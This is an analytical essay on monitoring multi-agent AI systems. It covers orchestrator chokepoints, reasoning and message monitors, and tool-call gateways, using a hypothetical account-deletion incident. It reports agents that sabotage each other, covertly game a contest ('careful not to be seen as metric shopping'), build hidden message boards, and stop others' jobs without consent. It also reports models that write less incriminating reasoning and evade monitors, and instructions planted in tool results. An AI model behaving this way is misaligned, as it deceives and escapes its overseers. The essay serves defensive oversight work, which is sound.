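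Some of the gap probably comes from how failures are attributed. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* notes that an orchestrator takes on extra work when it tries to correct its workers' errors, and failures that began with a worker can then be counted as the orchestrator's. Differences between systems and models must account for some of the rest. A range of 18% to 79% is too wide to help a company decide where to place monitors, so it should classify a few dozen of its own failures.

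A good hierarchy may raise the orchestrator's share of failures. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared three versions of a hierarchical system with four other ways of coordinating agents, over 1,000 runs each. The hierarchical versions succeeded more often, and failures in workers' execution fell from 51–65% to 13–21%. A larger share of the remaining failures came from how the upper levels allocated and adapted the work. A company whose orchestrator gives clear instructions should therefore expect more of its remaining problems to come from the plan.

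Those problems are difficult to find afterward. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, automated methods searched the logs of Magentic-One, a system with one orchestrator and several specialists, for the faulty step. They found it 52% of the time when it came late in the run and only 8% when it came early. This favors checking a plan when the orchestrator writes it, before thousands of lines are added to the log. It may also mean that bad plans look much like good ones, in which case a monitor will miss many of them whenever it checks.

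### When the orchestrator is what fails

One reason not to rely on the orchestrator is that its errors can spread to many agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without an inserted error, using three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six arrangements of agents. When every agent that read the shared input received a factual error, average accuracy fell by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, it fell by about 2–4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without the error, but it still lost 21–33 points, depending on the arrangement, when all its agents received it.

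The inserted errors were in the input and did not come from an orchestrator. A wrong instruction sent to every subagent should still have much the same effect, because in both cases the agents have no correct version to compare it with.

At the middle of each range, one shared error does about as much damage as seven local ones. Subagents could still cause most of the damage overall. A job in the invented system has ten delegations, so if the orchestrator and each subagent were equally likely to make an error, the subagents' errors would do somewhat more harm in total (10 × 3 points against about 21). This comparison is crude because it assumes that local errors add up and that results from question answering carry over to software maintenance.

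Reach matters in a different way when the orchestrator stops working. While reading Magentic-One's failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues repeatedly found the same crash. The model supplier's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator while it was reviewing its progress, which ended the run. A text search, which didn't depend on the AI annotator, found this crash in 26 of 58 failed runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. Human annotators had earlier blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25.

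The filter, a safeguard at the orchestrator, stopped the whole job but left output that looked like a result. A company that puts a blocking monitor in the same position needs to decide what the user receives when the monitor blocks the job or fails. An explicit "job stopped" message is much safer than the software's default output.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that an orchestrator's failure has a larger "blast radius" than a single worker's. It recommends saving the orchestrator's state durably and making its work replayable, which it says matters more for reliability than adding another worker. It also cites an experiment, MAS-FIRE, in which designs with feedback loops neutralized more than 40% of the inserted faults that had made a linear pipeline fail. So the damage from an orchestrator's failure depends partly on whether a downstream component can send a bad instruction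 back.

Anthropic's practice fits this view better than the idea of a single chokepoint. Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab that checks delegations, but it also runs the same checks inside every subagent.

### Wrong reports and ignored plans

Even a sound orchestrator depends on the results its workers return. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system whose workers finish each attempt with a status such as DONE, BLOCKED or INFEASIBLE. The status may not match what the worker achieved, usually because the model has hallucinated, so a separate mechanism tests whether the output meets the objective, whatever the worker reported. *BOAD* (2025) compares single agents with hierarchies on software repairs. In a minority of cases, the hierarchy, which had no such check, failed where a single agent succeeded, because a subagent passed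 on a wrong result and the orchestrator had little means of recovering.

A monitor that reads the same returned results as the orchestrator has the same weakness, so the return check in Claude Code reads the subagent's actions.

Subagents also depart from plans. In *OptAgent* (2026), a system for running buildings, specialist agents changed the orchestrator's plan in 17.3% of test cases, and did so more often when they were larger models than the orchestrator. Accuracy was lower when they changed the plan, especially on simple tasks, so the changes generally weren't correcting bad plans. If subagents in the invented system changed individual delegations at the same rate, they would carry out about 350 of each day's 2,000 differently from what the monitor had approved. Most of those changes would be harmless, such as skipping an unnecessary step, but a monitor at the orchestrator can't distinguish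 them from the harmful ones.

### Do hidden orchestrators behave worse?

In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) claims that the orchestrator position itself changes how a model behaves. The study consists of 365 simulations, each with five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader. Others had a hidden orchestrator that edited the group's messages, which the other agents saw as policy updates. The remaining groups had no leader. About half the groups also received a long set of ethical instructions. In 180 runs, the agents discussed increasingly coercive demands from an automated housing facility. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 runs and none in 60.

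The main measure is a "dissociation index" based on how the agents wrote in the first task:

$$D = z(\text{private}) + z(\text{protective}) - z(\text{sexual})$$

Here "private" is the share of actions in which agents wrote to themselves instead of to the group, and "protective" and "sexual" are counts of keywords. The $z$ means each quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average. Among groups with ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than those with a visible leader (0.975, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.55, from 25 runs of each). The orchestrators wrote privately in 44% of their actions, and their workers in 11%. That gap is 3.56 standard deviations, but Fukui hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

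The orchestrators' private writing has a much simpler explanation. They had been instructed that the other members couldn't directly see their statements, so they had little reason to address those members. Visible leaders also wrote privately about four times as often as their workers (21.5% against 5.4%), nearly the same ratio as in the hidden condition. The index is also hard to interpret because it counts protective language as a sign of dissociation, while the paper's title treats the loss of protective behavior as a harm and a second index in the study counts less protective language as a sign of "collective pathology". Either an increase or a decrease in protective language can therefore count against the hidden orchestrator.

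In the code review, all 125 groups with planted errors found at least one, and Fukui concludes that a check on outputs would miss the changes in the agents' internal states. But the keyword scoring also recorded at least one hit in all 60 runs with clean documents, so almost any group would pass by that standard. The keywords were much more frequent when there were errors to find, which suggests that the agents found them, but the task was too easy to reveal any difference between the three kinds of group. In 26 pilot runs with a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share that found an error fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds, but that is far too little data to attribute the decline to orchestration. Fukui registered the study's plan after collecting the data for the first task but before analyzing them.

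This is weak evidence that being hidden makes orchestrators dangerous. It does suggest that an orchestrator may put much of its text where the other agents can't see it when it believes nobody is listening. A monitor that reads only the orchestrator's outgoing messages would miss that text.

### AOrchestra: a monitor that sees no outside action

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, built a system that shows both what a monitor at the orchestrator can control and what it can't see. In many systems the orchestrator can act for itself as well as delegate. AOrchestra's can do only two things:

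$$\mathcal{A} = \{\text{Delegate}(I, C, T, M),\ \text{Finish}(y)\}$$

Each delegation creates a new subagent and specifies its instruction $I$, the context $C$ it receives, the tools $T$ it may use and the model $M$ it runs on. Finish ends the job and returns the answer $y$. The orchestrator never runs a command, opens a web page or edits a file.

This format is convenient for a monitor on delegations because the monitor can read the list $T$ before the subagent exists, and the subagent can use only the tools in that list. If the delegation to list inactive accounts includes a tool that can delete them, the monitor can remove that tool. The monitor can also check whether $C$ contains the user's original request, which would let the subagent notice a bad assignment.

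But a monitor that reads everything this orchestrator does will never read a command to delete an account. Its only evidence of such commands is what the subagent returns, which is typically a short summary, any relevant files, and error messages or logs if the work failed. The deletion of 4,312 accounts succeeded, so in AOrchestra the orchestrator would most likely have received the summary without the log.

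Companies may adopt this design for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as performance. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, AOrchestra answered 80% of questions correctly on the first attempt using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The best of the other agent frameworks that Ruan and colleagues tested with the same model answered 66%. Separating planning from execution helps the orchestrator focus on planning, but it also means that the most informative record of what happened is outside the orchestrator.

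### A test for a real chokepoint

An orchestrator is a chokepoint for the assignment of work if it meets four conditions:

1. It creates every agent. No subagent, script or person can start another agent in the job without a delegation from the orchestrator.
2. It grants every permission. A subagent can't use a tool or credential that its delegation didn't include.
3. It carries every message. Subagents have no shared store, file or service through which they can reach each other directly.
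4. Something outside the orchestrator enforces the first three conditions, so that they still hold when the orchestrator makes a mistake or someone has taken it over.

The fourth is the easiest to overlook. Subagents may not follow an instruction to communicate only with the orchestrator. The agents that METR investigated were supposed to be isolated, but they built a message board.

| | Creates every agent | Grants every permission | Carries every message | Outside enforcement |
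|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | Yes | Yes, through the tool list | Only if subagents can't leave each other files | The software behind Delegate limits the tools |
| Anthropic's 1,000-agent mathematics run | No, the surrounding software set up all 1,000 | No | No | A gateway, which doesn't depend on the lead agent |
| The invented system | Yes | No, any agent can use the password in the repository | No, agents can use the package store | Only for web traffic |

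In the mathematics run, agents could coordinate outside the orchestrator's messages even though one agent appeared to be in charge. Martin says one lead agent split the work among 999 helpers, which were supposed to consult the lead if a task was unclear. But all 1,000 also had access to a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes, and to a shared code repository. A monitor on the lead's messages would have missed the coordination that happened there.

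The agents' requests to the database and the repository, and their calls to the model, all went through the gateway outside the sandboxes. An agent therefore could not communicate with the others or get further output from the model without using the gateway. A monitor there would still see this traffic even if the lead agent stopped working or misled the helpers.

The invented company could make its orchestrator pass the test by adding a small service, outside every sandbox, that starts subagents only for delegations the monitor has approved. The service would give each subagent a temporary credential that names the job and works only for the tools on its list, and the database and other services would refuse any request without one. The company would also have to replace the old database password and remove the subagents' permission to write to the package store. The monitor should read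 the copy of the delegation that this service acts on, since the orchestrator's log could differ from what it sent.

The company can then check the first condition every day by comparing the number of delegations the monitor approved with the number of subagents the sandboxes ran. If the monitor approved 2,000 delegations and the sandboxes ran 2,013 subagents, then 13 of them ran without an approved delegation. The company can check permissions in a similar way, by looking for credentials in use that the service never issued. Messages are harder to check because counting the known channels doesn't reveal hidden ones.

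Even then, a subagent with an approved delegation and a valid credential can still run the wrong command.

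## Monitoring subagents and the messages between them

A subagent usually writes out some reasoning before it runs a command. Suppose subagent 7 in the load-test job looks through its list of accounts and writes, "Some of these customers ordered something last spring. Deleting them seems drastic, but the assignment says inactive accounts." It then deletes all 4,312 and reports no errors. The orchestrator never sees the subagent's doubt, which was the last warning before the deletion.

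A monitor that reads the subagents can see it, and can also detect when a subagent drops or changes part of its assignment, which a monitor on delegations can't. If it reads several subagents together, it may find them working against each other, or agreeing on something that none of them checked.

### How a reasoning monitor works

A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model. Besides the chain of thought, it reads other relevant information, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). For subagent 7, it would work like this:

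1. The software that runs the subagent copies its chain of thought to the monitor, either after every step or once the run has ended.
2. The software adds context: the delegation, the tool calls and their results, and preferably the user's original request.
3. The monitor's instructions tell it what to look for, such as a plan that goes beyond the assignment or a doubt that the agent doesn't report.
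4. The monitor returns a score, the passage behind the score and a short explanation. Here it might return 7 out of 10, the sentence about last spring's orders, and "The agent doubts the deletion but goes ahead without asking."
5. Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above it, the software alerts a person or, in the case of a blocking monitor, holds the next tool call.

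Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false-alarm rate.

The context in step 2 makes a large difference. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's tests, which compare monitors that see only the inputs and reasoning, monitors that see actions without reasoning, and full-context monitors that see everything. For a subagent, full context should include the user's request as well as the delegation.

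OpenAI has run a monitor like this over its staff's coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, it covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. That is at most one alert per 10,000 runs, so at the same rate the invented system's 2,000 subagent runs a day would produce at most one alert every five days. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had separately reported, which suggests it misses little that people notice. Its recall is still unknown, because nobody knows how many harmful runs both the employees and the monitor missed.

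### How far to trust written reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must reflect the computation that produced the action. The monitor must recognize harm in the reasoning and perform better with it than with the actions alone.

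The 2025 evidence on these conditions was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which covers 13 evaluations in 24 environments, reports that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than reading only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

Monitoring became harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that a score for that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9% at matched lengths, and that a monitor that read only the reasoning had recall below 11% when the testers told Astra to evade oversight. That test was close to a worst case, so the recall figure doesn't represent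 ordinary work. Giving the monitor the actions as well didn't fully solve the problem. The system card, which The Stack quotes, reports that Astra's full-context monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

Astra also seems to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But if the monitor that raised those flags reads the models' reasoning, a model that writes less incriminating text would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least some of the drop probably reflects better behavior.

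Other labs report milder versions of the same trend. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Subagents' reasoning in particular has also become hard to read. When OpenAI published examples from a recent case of misbehavior, it printed plain-language interpretations next to the originals.

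Orchestration probably makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and an orchestrator splits a long job into smaller parts. A subagent that only has to delete the accounts on a list may need to write almost no reasoning. A reasoning monitor on 20 subagents could therefore be less useful than published tests on long single-agent tasks suggest. I'm not aware of a direct test of this.

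*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examines agents that encounter instructions planted in material such as web pages and e-mails. Reasoning monitors built on cheaper models missed decisions the agents had already made. Reading early didn't help much either, because the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for only about a third of the remaining variation in what the agent would do. A blocking monitor should therefore wait for the reasoning to finish, and a company that uses a small monitor model to save money may lose much of the benefit of monitoring.

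An alarm from a reasoning monitor is much better evidence than the absence of one. Suppose one subagent run in 1,000 is harmful. If the monitor has 90% recall, a run without an alarm has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. At 11% recall, the chance is still about 1 in 1,120, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that the run is safe.

Davies and Bearman say developers withhold raw reasoning from customers because competitors could train on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Those customers can't run a reasoning monitor themselves, so they depend on the developer's monitoring, which OpenAI now applies to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. However, a developer may not know which runs belong to the same job, and if the subagents use models from several developers, no developer sees the whole job.

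### Messages: sent, read and true

Messages between agents are easier to collect because they pass through the company's own software. The monitor has to cover shared stores as well as official channels, because OpenAI's agents used a package service as a message board. It also needs to record more than the text of the messages.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows why. It compared teams of agents, in which simulated users had separate agents that had to share something, with a single agent that served everyone. In one of the four environments, agents put together a group food order or a booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94–99% of completed team runs, but had it in context when ordering in only 47–67%. The order honored the request 56–68% of the time when the request was in that agent's context,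 and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't.

A log of sent messages would show almost no problems here, so the monitor has to compare the time each message entered the recipient's context with the time of the action. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded when a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the rule. Enforcing the rule doesn't require a language model.

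Messages can also be false. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its own information didn't support. This rate is approximate because another Claude model judged the claims, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones. A monitor can catch such a claim only if it has access to what the sender had read.

### Two clean records and one fault

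Suppose two employees of the invented company submit unrelated jobs. Job 118 is to free up disk space, and job 131 is to clean up after Monday's failed data migration. The company forbids agents from deleting the last backup.

| Time | Subagent 4, job 118 | Subagent 12, job 131 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Lists the backups: Sunday, Monday | |
| 14:02:14 | | Lists the backups: Sunday, Monday |
| 14:02:31 | Deletes Sunday's, because Monday's is newer | |
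| 14:02:40 | | Deletes Monday's, because the migration may have damaged it and Sunday's still exists |

Each subagent checked the rule and gave a sensible reason. A monitor that reads either subagent's full record, including its reasoning, has nothing to flag. But the company now has no backups, so nobody can restore the customers' accounts if subagent 7 deletes them that afternoon.

A monitor can detect the fault only by comparing the two records. A simple rule would catch it by flagging agent $i$ if another agent $j$ changed a shared resource $r$ after $i$ last read $r$ and before $i$ acted on $r$.

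$$t_{\text{read}}(i, r) < t_{\text{write}}(j, r) < t_{\text{write}}(i, r)$$

Subagent 12 read the list of backups at 14:02:14, subagent 4 changed it at 14:02:31, and subagent 12 acted at 14:02:40. If the rule ran as a blocking monitor, it would make subagent 12 list the backups again before acting, and subagent 12 would find only one. Database software has long used checks of this kind.

A monitor at the orchestrator wouldn't help, because neither plan mentions the other job. The records have to be joined by resource, not by job.

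Other faults do show up within a job. In the load-test job, suppose the subagent repairing the clean-up script reads in the log that the script left 600 test accounts behind, while subagent 7 deletes 4,312 accounts. Neither number is alarming alone, but together they show that at least 3,712 of the deletions were mistakes.

Joining the records also keeps the number of comparisons manageable. The system's 2,000 subagent runs a day form almost two million pairs, but only 9,000 are within the same job. For shared resources, the monitor needs to compare only runs that used the same resource at about the same time. Every record therefore needs the time and a consistent name for the resource, as well as the job number and the agent's identity. If the backup store appears as "backups" in one subagent's log and as a server address in another's, the rule will never fire.

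Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to a group. He cites OpenAI agents that justified continuing the Hugging Face attack partly on the grounds that their peers were doing it. One agent giving this reason may mean little, but a monitor that counted such remarks across agents could detect the behavior spreading.

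Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents can't prevent group failures by themselves. They simulated 15 kinds of failure, changing only how the agents interacted and using an outside measure to decide whether each failure had occurred. Sellers began keeping prices high without any explicit channel for coordinating. Agents that shared scarce computing time sometimes favored each other and left others waiting. Warnings and instructions to behave fairly often weren't enough when the environment didn't enforce them.

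That is good evidence against relying on instructions, but weaker evidence against monitoring single agents, since a good monitor might catch some of these failures from one agent's reasoning. However, the failure in the backup example can happen without any bad incentive or bad reasoning, so even an excellent monitor that reads one agent at a time will miss some failures.

### Conflicting assignments

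Anthropic tested what happens when agents receive assignments that can't all succeed. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first won by force and then backed down.

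A monitor on one agent would have detected the sabotage but could easily have misread the cause, because in any one agent's record the other agents look like attackers. Comparing the three assignments would have revealed the conflict before any agent started. In the invented system, such assignments could come from two employees' jobs, so the comparison has to cover all open jobs that touch the same program.

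Truces between agents also need checking. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. One agent's reasoning shows it choosing criteria that would favor its own language while being "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Its proposal to the others sounded neutral, so a message monitor would have recorded a peaceful settlement. Only a monitor that read the agent's reasoning could have detected the motive.

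### Large groups and easy agreement

Anthropic's larger experiments, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game, produced less conflict, but not always because the agents worked together well. As the groups grew, a smaller share of proposed code changes made it into the game, and the drop was steep for the older models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mostly by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. A monitor that counted only conflicts would have rated groups highly even when their agents had barely worked together.

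In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 using about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were in places the independent agents hadn't been told to look, and in the areas both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Working together doesn't always cause trouble, particularly when one agent's mistake can't damage another's work.

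Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency led agents to flood a shared job queue with 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted only 117 of them. A counter on the queue would catch this sooner than a monitor that reads each agent's reasons for retrying.

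Agreement can also hide missing information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice where the facts they all knew favored the wrong option and the facts only individual agents knew favored the right one. Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. To catch this failure, a monitor would have to compare what each agent knew with what it told the group, since the discussion might look reasonable.

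Deference to a leader makes agreement even less informative. Huang and colleagues found that agents abandoned plans that met the required standards once a designated authority favored something else. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents helped make its agents defer to each other. If ten subagents go along with an orchestrator's plan, their agreement shouldn't count as ten independent checks. For the same reason, Anderson recommends that a monitor be a different model from the agents it reads, ideally from a different family.

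### When a leader helps

*Worse Together* tested leaders in three of its environments and found that whether an orchestrator fixes these problems depends on what the group lacks. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

| Environment | Team without a leader | One agent for everyone | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A leader. When told to rank jobs by value, it took teams of 4 and 8 past the single agent, but not teams of 16 |
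| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | A leader with a priority order (97%), but agents that simply knew the order did about as well |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 70.5% success | 84.3% | Stricter instructions to every agent (95.3%) |
| Group orders and bookings | Honored the special request about half as often as the single agent | | Making agents read their messages. A leader did no better than a rerun (47% against 46%) |

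With the shared budget, no agent took charge of priorities. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A leader could fix that, but not an order that went out before anyone had read the request. In its game experiment, Anthropic also named one agent chief executive. This made little difference, but the games were so poor under every arrangement that the test could hardly have shown a benefit.

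Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different users, so their results apply more directly to separate jobs that meet at a shared resource than to subagents within one job. The merge-queue result with a leader also comes from only 15 runs per model. Still, a company that adds an orchestrator shouldn't assume that doing so takes care of unread messages or conflicts between jobs.

Good group results can also hide bad conduct. In the shared-budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, so a monitor that checked only the score would have rated them better.

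### What it costs

Monitoring subagents means reading a lot of text. If each of the invented system's 40,000 daily tool calls comes with 300 words of reasoning, the total is 12 million words a day, which would take about 100 people working full shifts to read. A model can read that much, but the cost depends on how the monitor is designed. If a subagent makes 20 calls, it writes 6,000 words of reasoning, but a monitor that rereads everything so far at each call processes 63,000.

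Teams of agents also produce more work to monitor. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found that teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents on a coding benchmark, and that the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. The cost of monitoring will probably rise roughly in proportion. OpenAI describes the computing cost of monitoring Astra's outside use as "significant".

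Monitoring also creates privacy risks. Subagents' reasoning may repeat customer data, passwords or an employee's complaint about a colleague, and joining the records makes it easier to follow one person across many jobs. The company can remove credentials before storing the text and delete the full text after a few weeks. The rule that catches the backup fault needs only identities, times and resource names, so it can keep running after the text is deleted.

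The least obvious problem comes from using the monitor's alarms in training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehavior and led models to hide their intent. A company could create the same pressure by accident, for example by fine-tuning its subagents on the runs that raised the fewest alarms. It can still use the alarms to fix permissions, assignments and tools, but it shouldn't use them to train the agents.

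## Checking tool calls before they run

Subagent 7 deleted 4,312 accounts with one tool call. Monitors on the plan, the delegation or the subagent's reasoning could have caught the mistake earlier, but the last chance to prevent the damage was just before the call ran. A blocking monitor at that point also checks what the agent is about to do, regardless of what the agent has written about its intentions.

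### From request to result

Suppose the invented company now sends every call to a shared service through its gateway. The deletion would go through these steps:

1. Subagent 7 writes the call, which is to delete all accounts marked inactive from the customer database. The sandbox forwards it with a temporary token that identifies the subagent and the job.
2. The gateway looks up the token and finds the delegation behind it and the tools that the delegation allows.
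3. Fixed rules examine the call. They can allow it, refuse it or leave it undecided.
4. A model examines each undecided call in context. It can allow the call, refuse it or refer it to a person.
5. If there is a referral, the person sees the call, its likely effect and the reason for the referral, and decides.
6. The gateway adds the database password and runs exactly the call that passed the checks.
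7. The gateway records the call and the decision, examines the result and returns it to the subagent.

The subagent can't skip the gateway because it doesn't have the password. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses the same principle. According to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs the agent's code. The virtual machine gets only a limited session token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. Because those credentials never enter the virtual machine, they can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

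In step 6, the gateway has to run the same request it checked. It shouldn't rely on the agent's transcript, since METR found transcripts in which the command shown wasn't the command that ran. Approvals should also expire. If a person takes 40 minutes to approve the deletion, other subagents may have changed the database by then, so the gateway should recount the affected accounts and ask for approval again if the number has changed.

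Tool results need to be checked because a web page or file can contain planted instructions. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect results before the model reads them, and Anthropic says a small, fast model is enough for this. Anthropic prefers to inspect results live, despite the added delay, because once planted instructions have steered an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorized call. Summaries from subagents need the same check. An orchestrator may trust a summary more than a raw web page because the summary came from inside the system, even though it may repeat instructions planted in the page.

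### What fixed rules can decide

Rules run before the model because they are fast and predictable, and can't be bypassed by persuasion. Suppose 85% of the hypothetical system's calls only read files or search code, and the rules allow these immediately. In a job with 200 calls, the model then checks the remaining 30. At two seconds each, these checks add one minute to the job, compared with nearly seven if the model checked every call.

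The most useful rules limit the effects of a tool call. A rule that no subagent may delete more than 100 customer records without a person's approval would have paused the deletion, even though it doesn't mention load tests or inactive customers. Cowork has a similar control for files, where a folder can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. Most maintenance work on the invented company's database could probably be done under the last of these settings.

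Rules about destinations permit more than they appear to. Cowork's proxy originally checked only where a request was going, and an outside report showed that files could leave through an address the product needs to work. Anthropic now regards approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there, and its proxy also checks that requests to that address carry the session's own token. For the invented company, "subagents may contact the package store" is a poor rule because it permits writing as well as reading.

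### A rule-based monitor that mostly abstained

Simple rules can catch less than people expect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that uses no language model on agents that answered questions and carried out tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. One rule stopped an agent at its second malformed or failed call. Another withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. In either case the monitor abstained, so the user got no answer.

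With GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. This looks like a big improvement. But an abstention never counts as a wrong answer, so a monitor that abstained on the same share of tasks at random would have reduced the wrong answers to

$$0.558 \times (1 - 0.335) = 0.371$$

or 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from stopping the right tasks.

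Even those 4 points depend on a crude scoring method, which searched the answer for words from a reference text. The reference texts described the tasks and didn't contain the correct answers, so Gurram built a stricter validator that checks the calls, their inputs, the resulting state and the values in the answer. On the 475 tasks it could score, the agent without the monitor got 331 wrong and 144 right. The monitor abstained on 100 of the 331 and 86 of the 144. If we treat the wrong answers as the harmful episodes, the monitor's recall was 30% and its false-alarm rate 60%, so it was more likely to stop a task the agent would have got right than one it would have got wrong.

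The exact rates are uncertain because the runs with and without the monitor were separate, and two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of the labels. Still, the results don't support using this monitor to pick out wrong answers. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools, but Gurram withdrew that claim.

The failed-call rule did better than the number rule. By the cruder scoring, 85% of its abstentions were on tasks that the unmonitored agent got wrong, compared with 24% for the number rule. The number rule sometimes flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. But the failed-call rule was useful mainly because the agents' prompt left out which inputs each tool needed. When Gurram added that information, most malformed calls disappeared, and the rule fired on only 2.7% of runs.

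The monitor could not detect two kinds of failure:

- **Valid calls with the wrong input.** Gurram replaced one input in the first call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London. The failed-call rule fired on 3.2% of these runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without the replacement, since the altered calls ran normally.
- **Results invented without any call.** If an agent reports an appointment that it never booked, there is no tool output for the rules to examine.

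Replacing a single input with a wrong one raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% over 1,085 pairs of runs, and from 26.3% to 71.0% in the 376 pairs where the agent's calls ran without errors. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly. Newer models would probably recover more often, but a rule that checks only whether a call is well formed doesn't get better as models improve.

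Deleting "inactive" accounts when the user meant load-test accounts is the same kind of error. Gurram suggests comparing a call's inputs with the original request. In a replay, this comparison separated altered calls from normal ones. That was partly because of how the test was constructed, so the idea is promising but doesn't have much evidence yet.

The rules took about 7 microseconds per run, while the agents' models took 3.6 seconds, so a company has no reason to leave such rules out. But it should compare any rule that stops work with a baseline that stops the same amount at random.

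### What the checker needs to know

A checker can interpret subagent 7's call very differently depending on what else it reads.

| What the checker reads | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| The call alone | A subagent with the right permissions wants to run a valid command |
| The call and the delegation | The command matches the assignment |
| The call, the delegation and the user's request | The user asked for the deletion of fake accounts from a load test, and the assignment is about inactive accounts |
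| All of these, plus a count and a sample from the database | The command would delete 4,312 accounts, some of which belong to people who placed orders last spring |

The delegation repeats the orchestrator's mistake, so the checker also needs the user's request, taken from a record that the orchestrator can't edit. For the last row, the checker needs information that isn't in any agent's text. The gateway can get it by first running a harmless query that counts the accounts matching the command and fetches ten of them. This takes a second or two and is probably the most useful thing the gateway can do before an irreversible action.

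A tool call can also omit most of what it will do. If a subagent asks to run a script called "cleanup", the checker has to read the script to know what it does. Builds and tests also need this check, because they run whatever code is in the repository at the time. A company that checks only commands, and not the edits that create these files, may have no chance to review the code before it runs.

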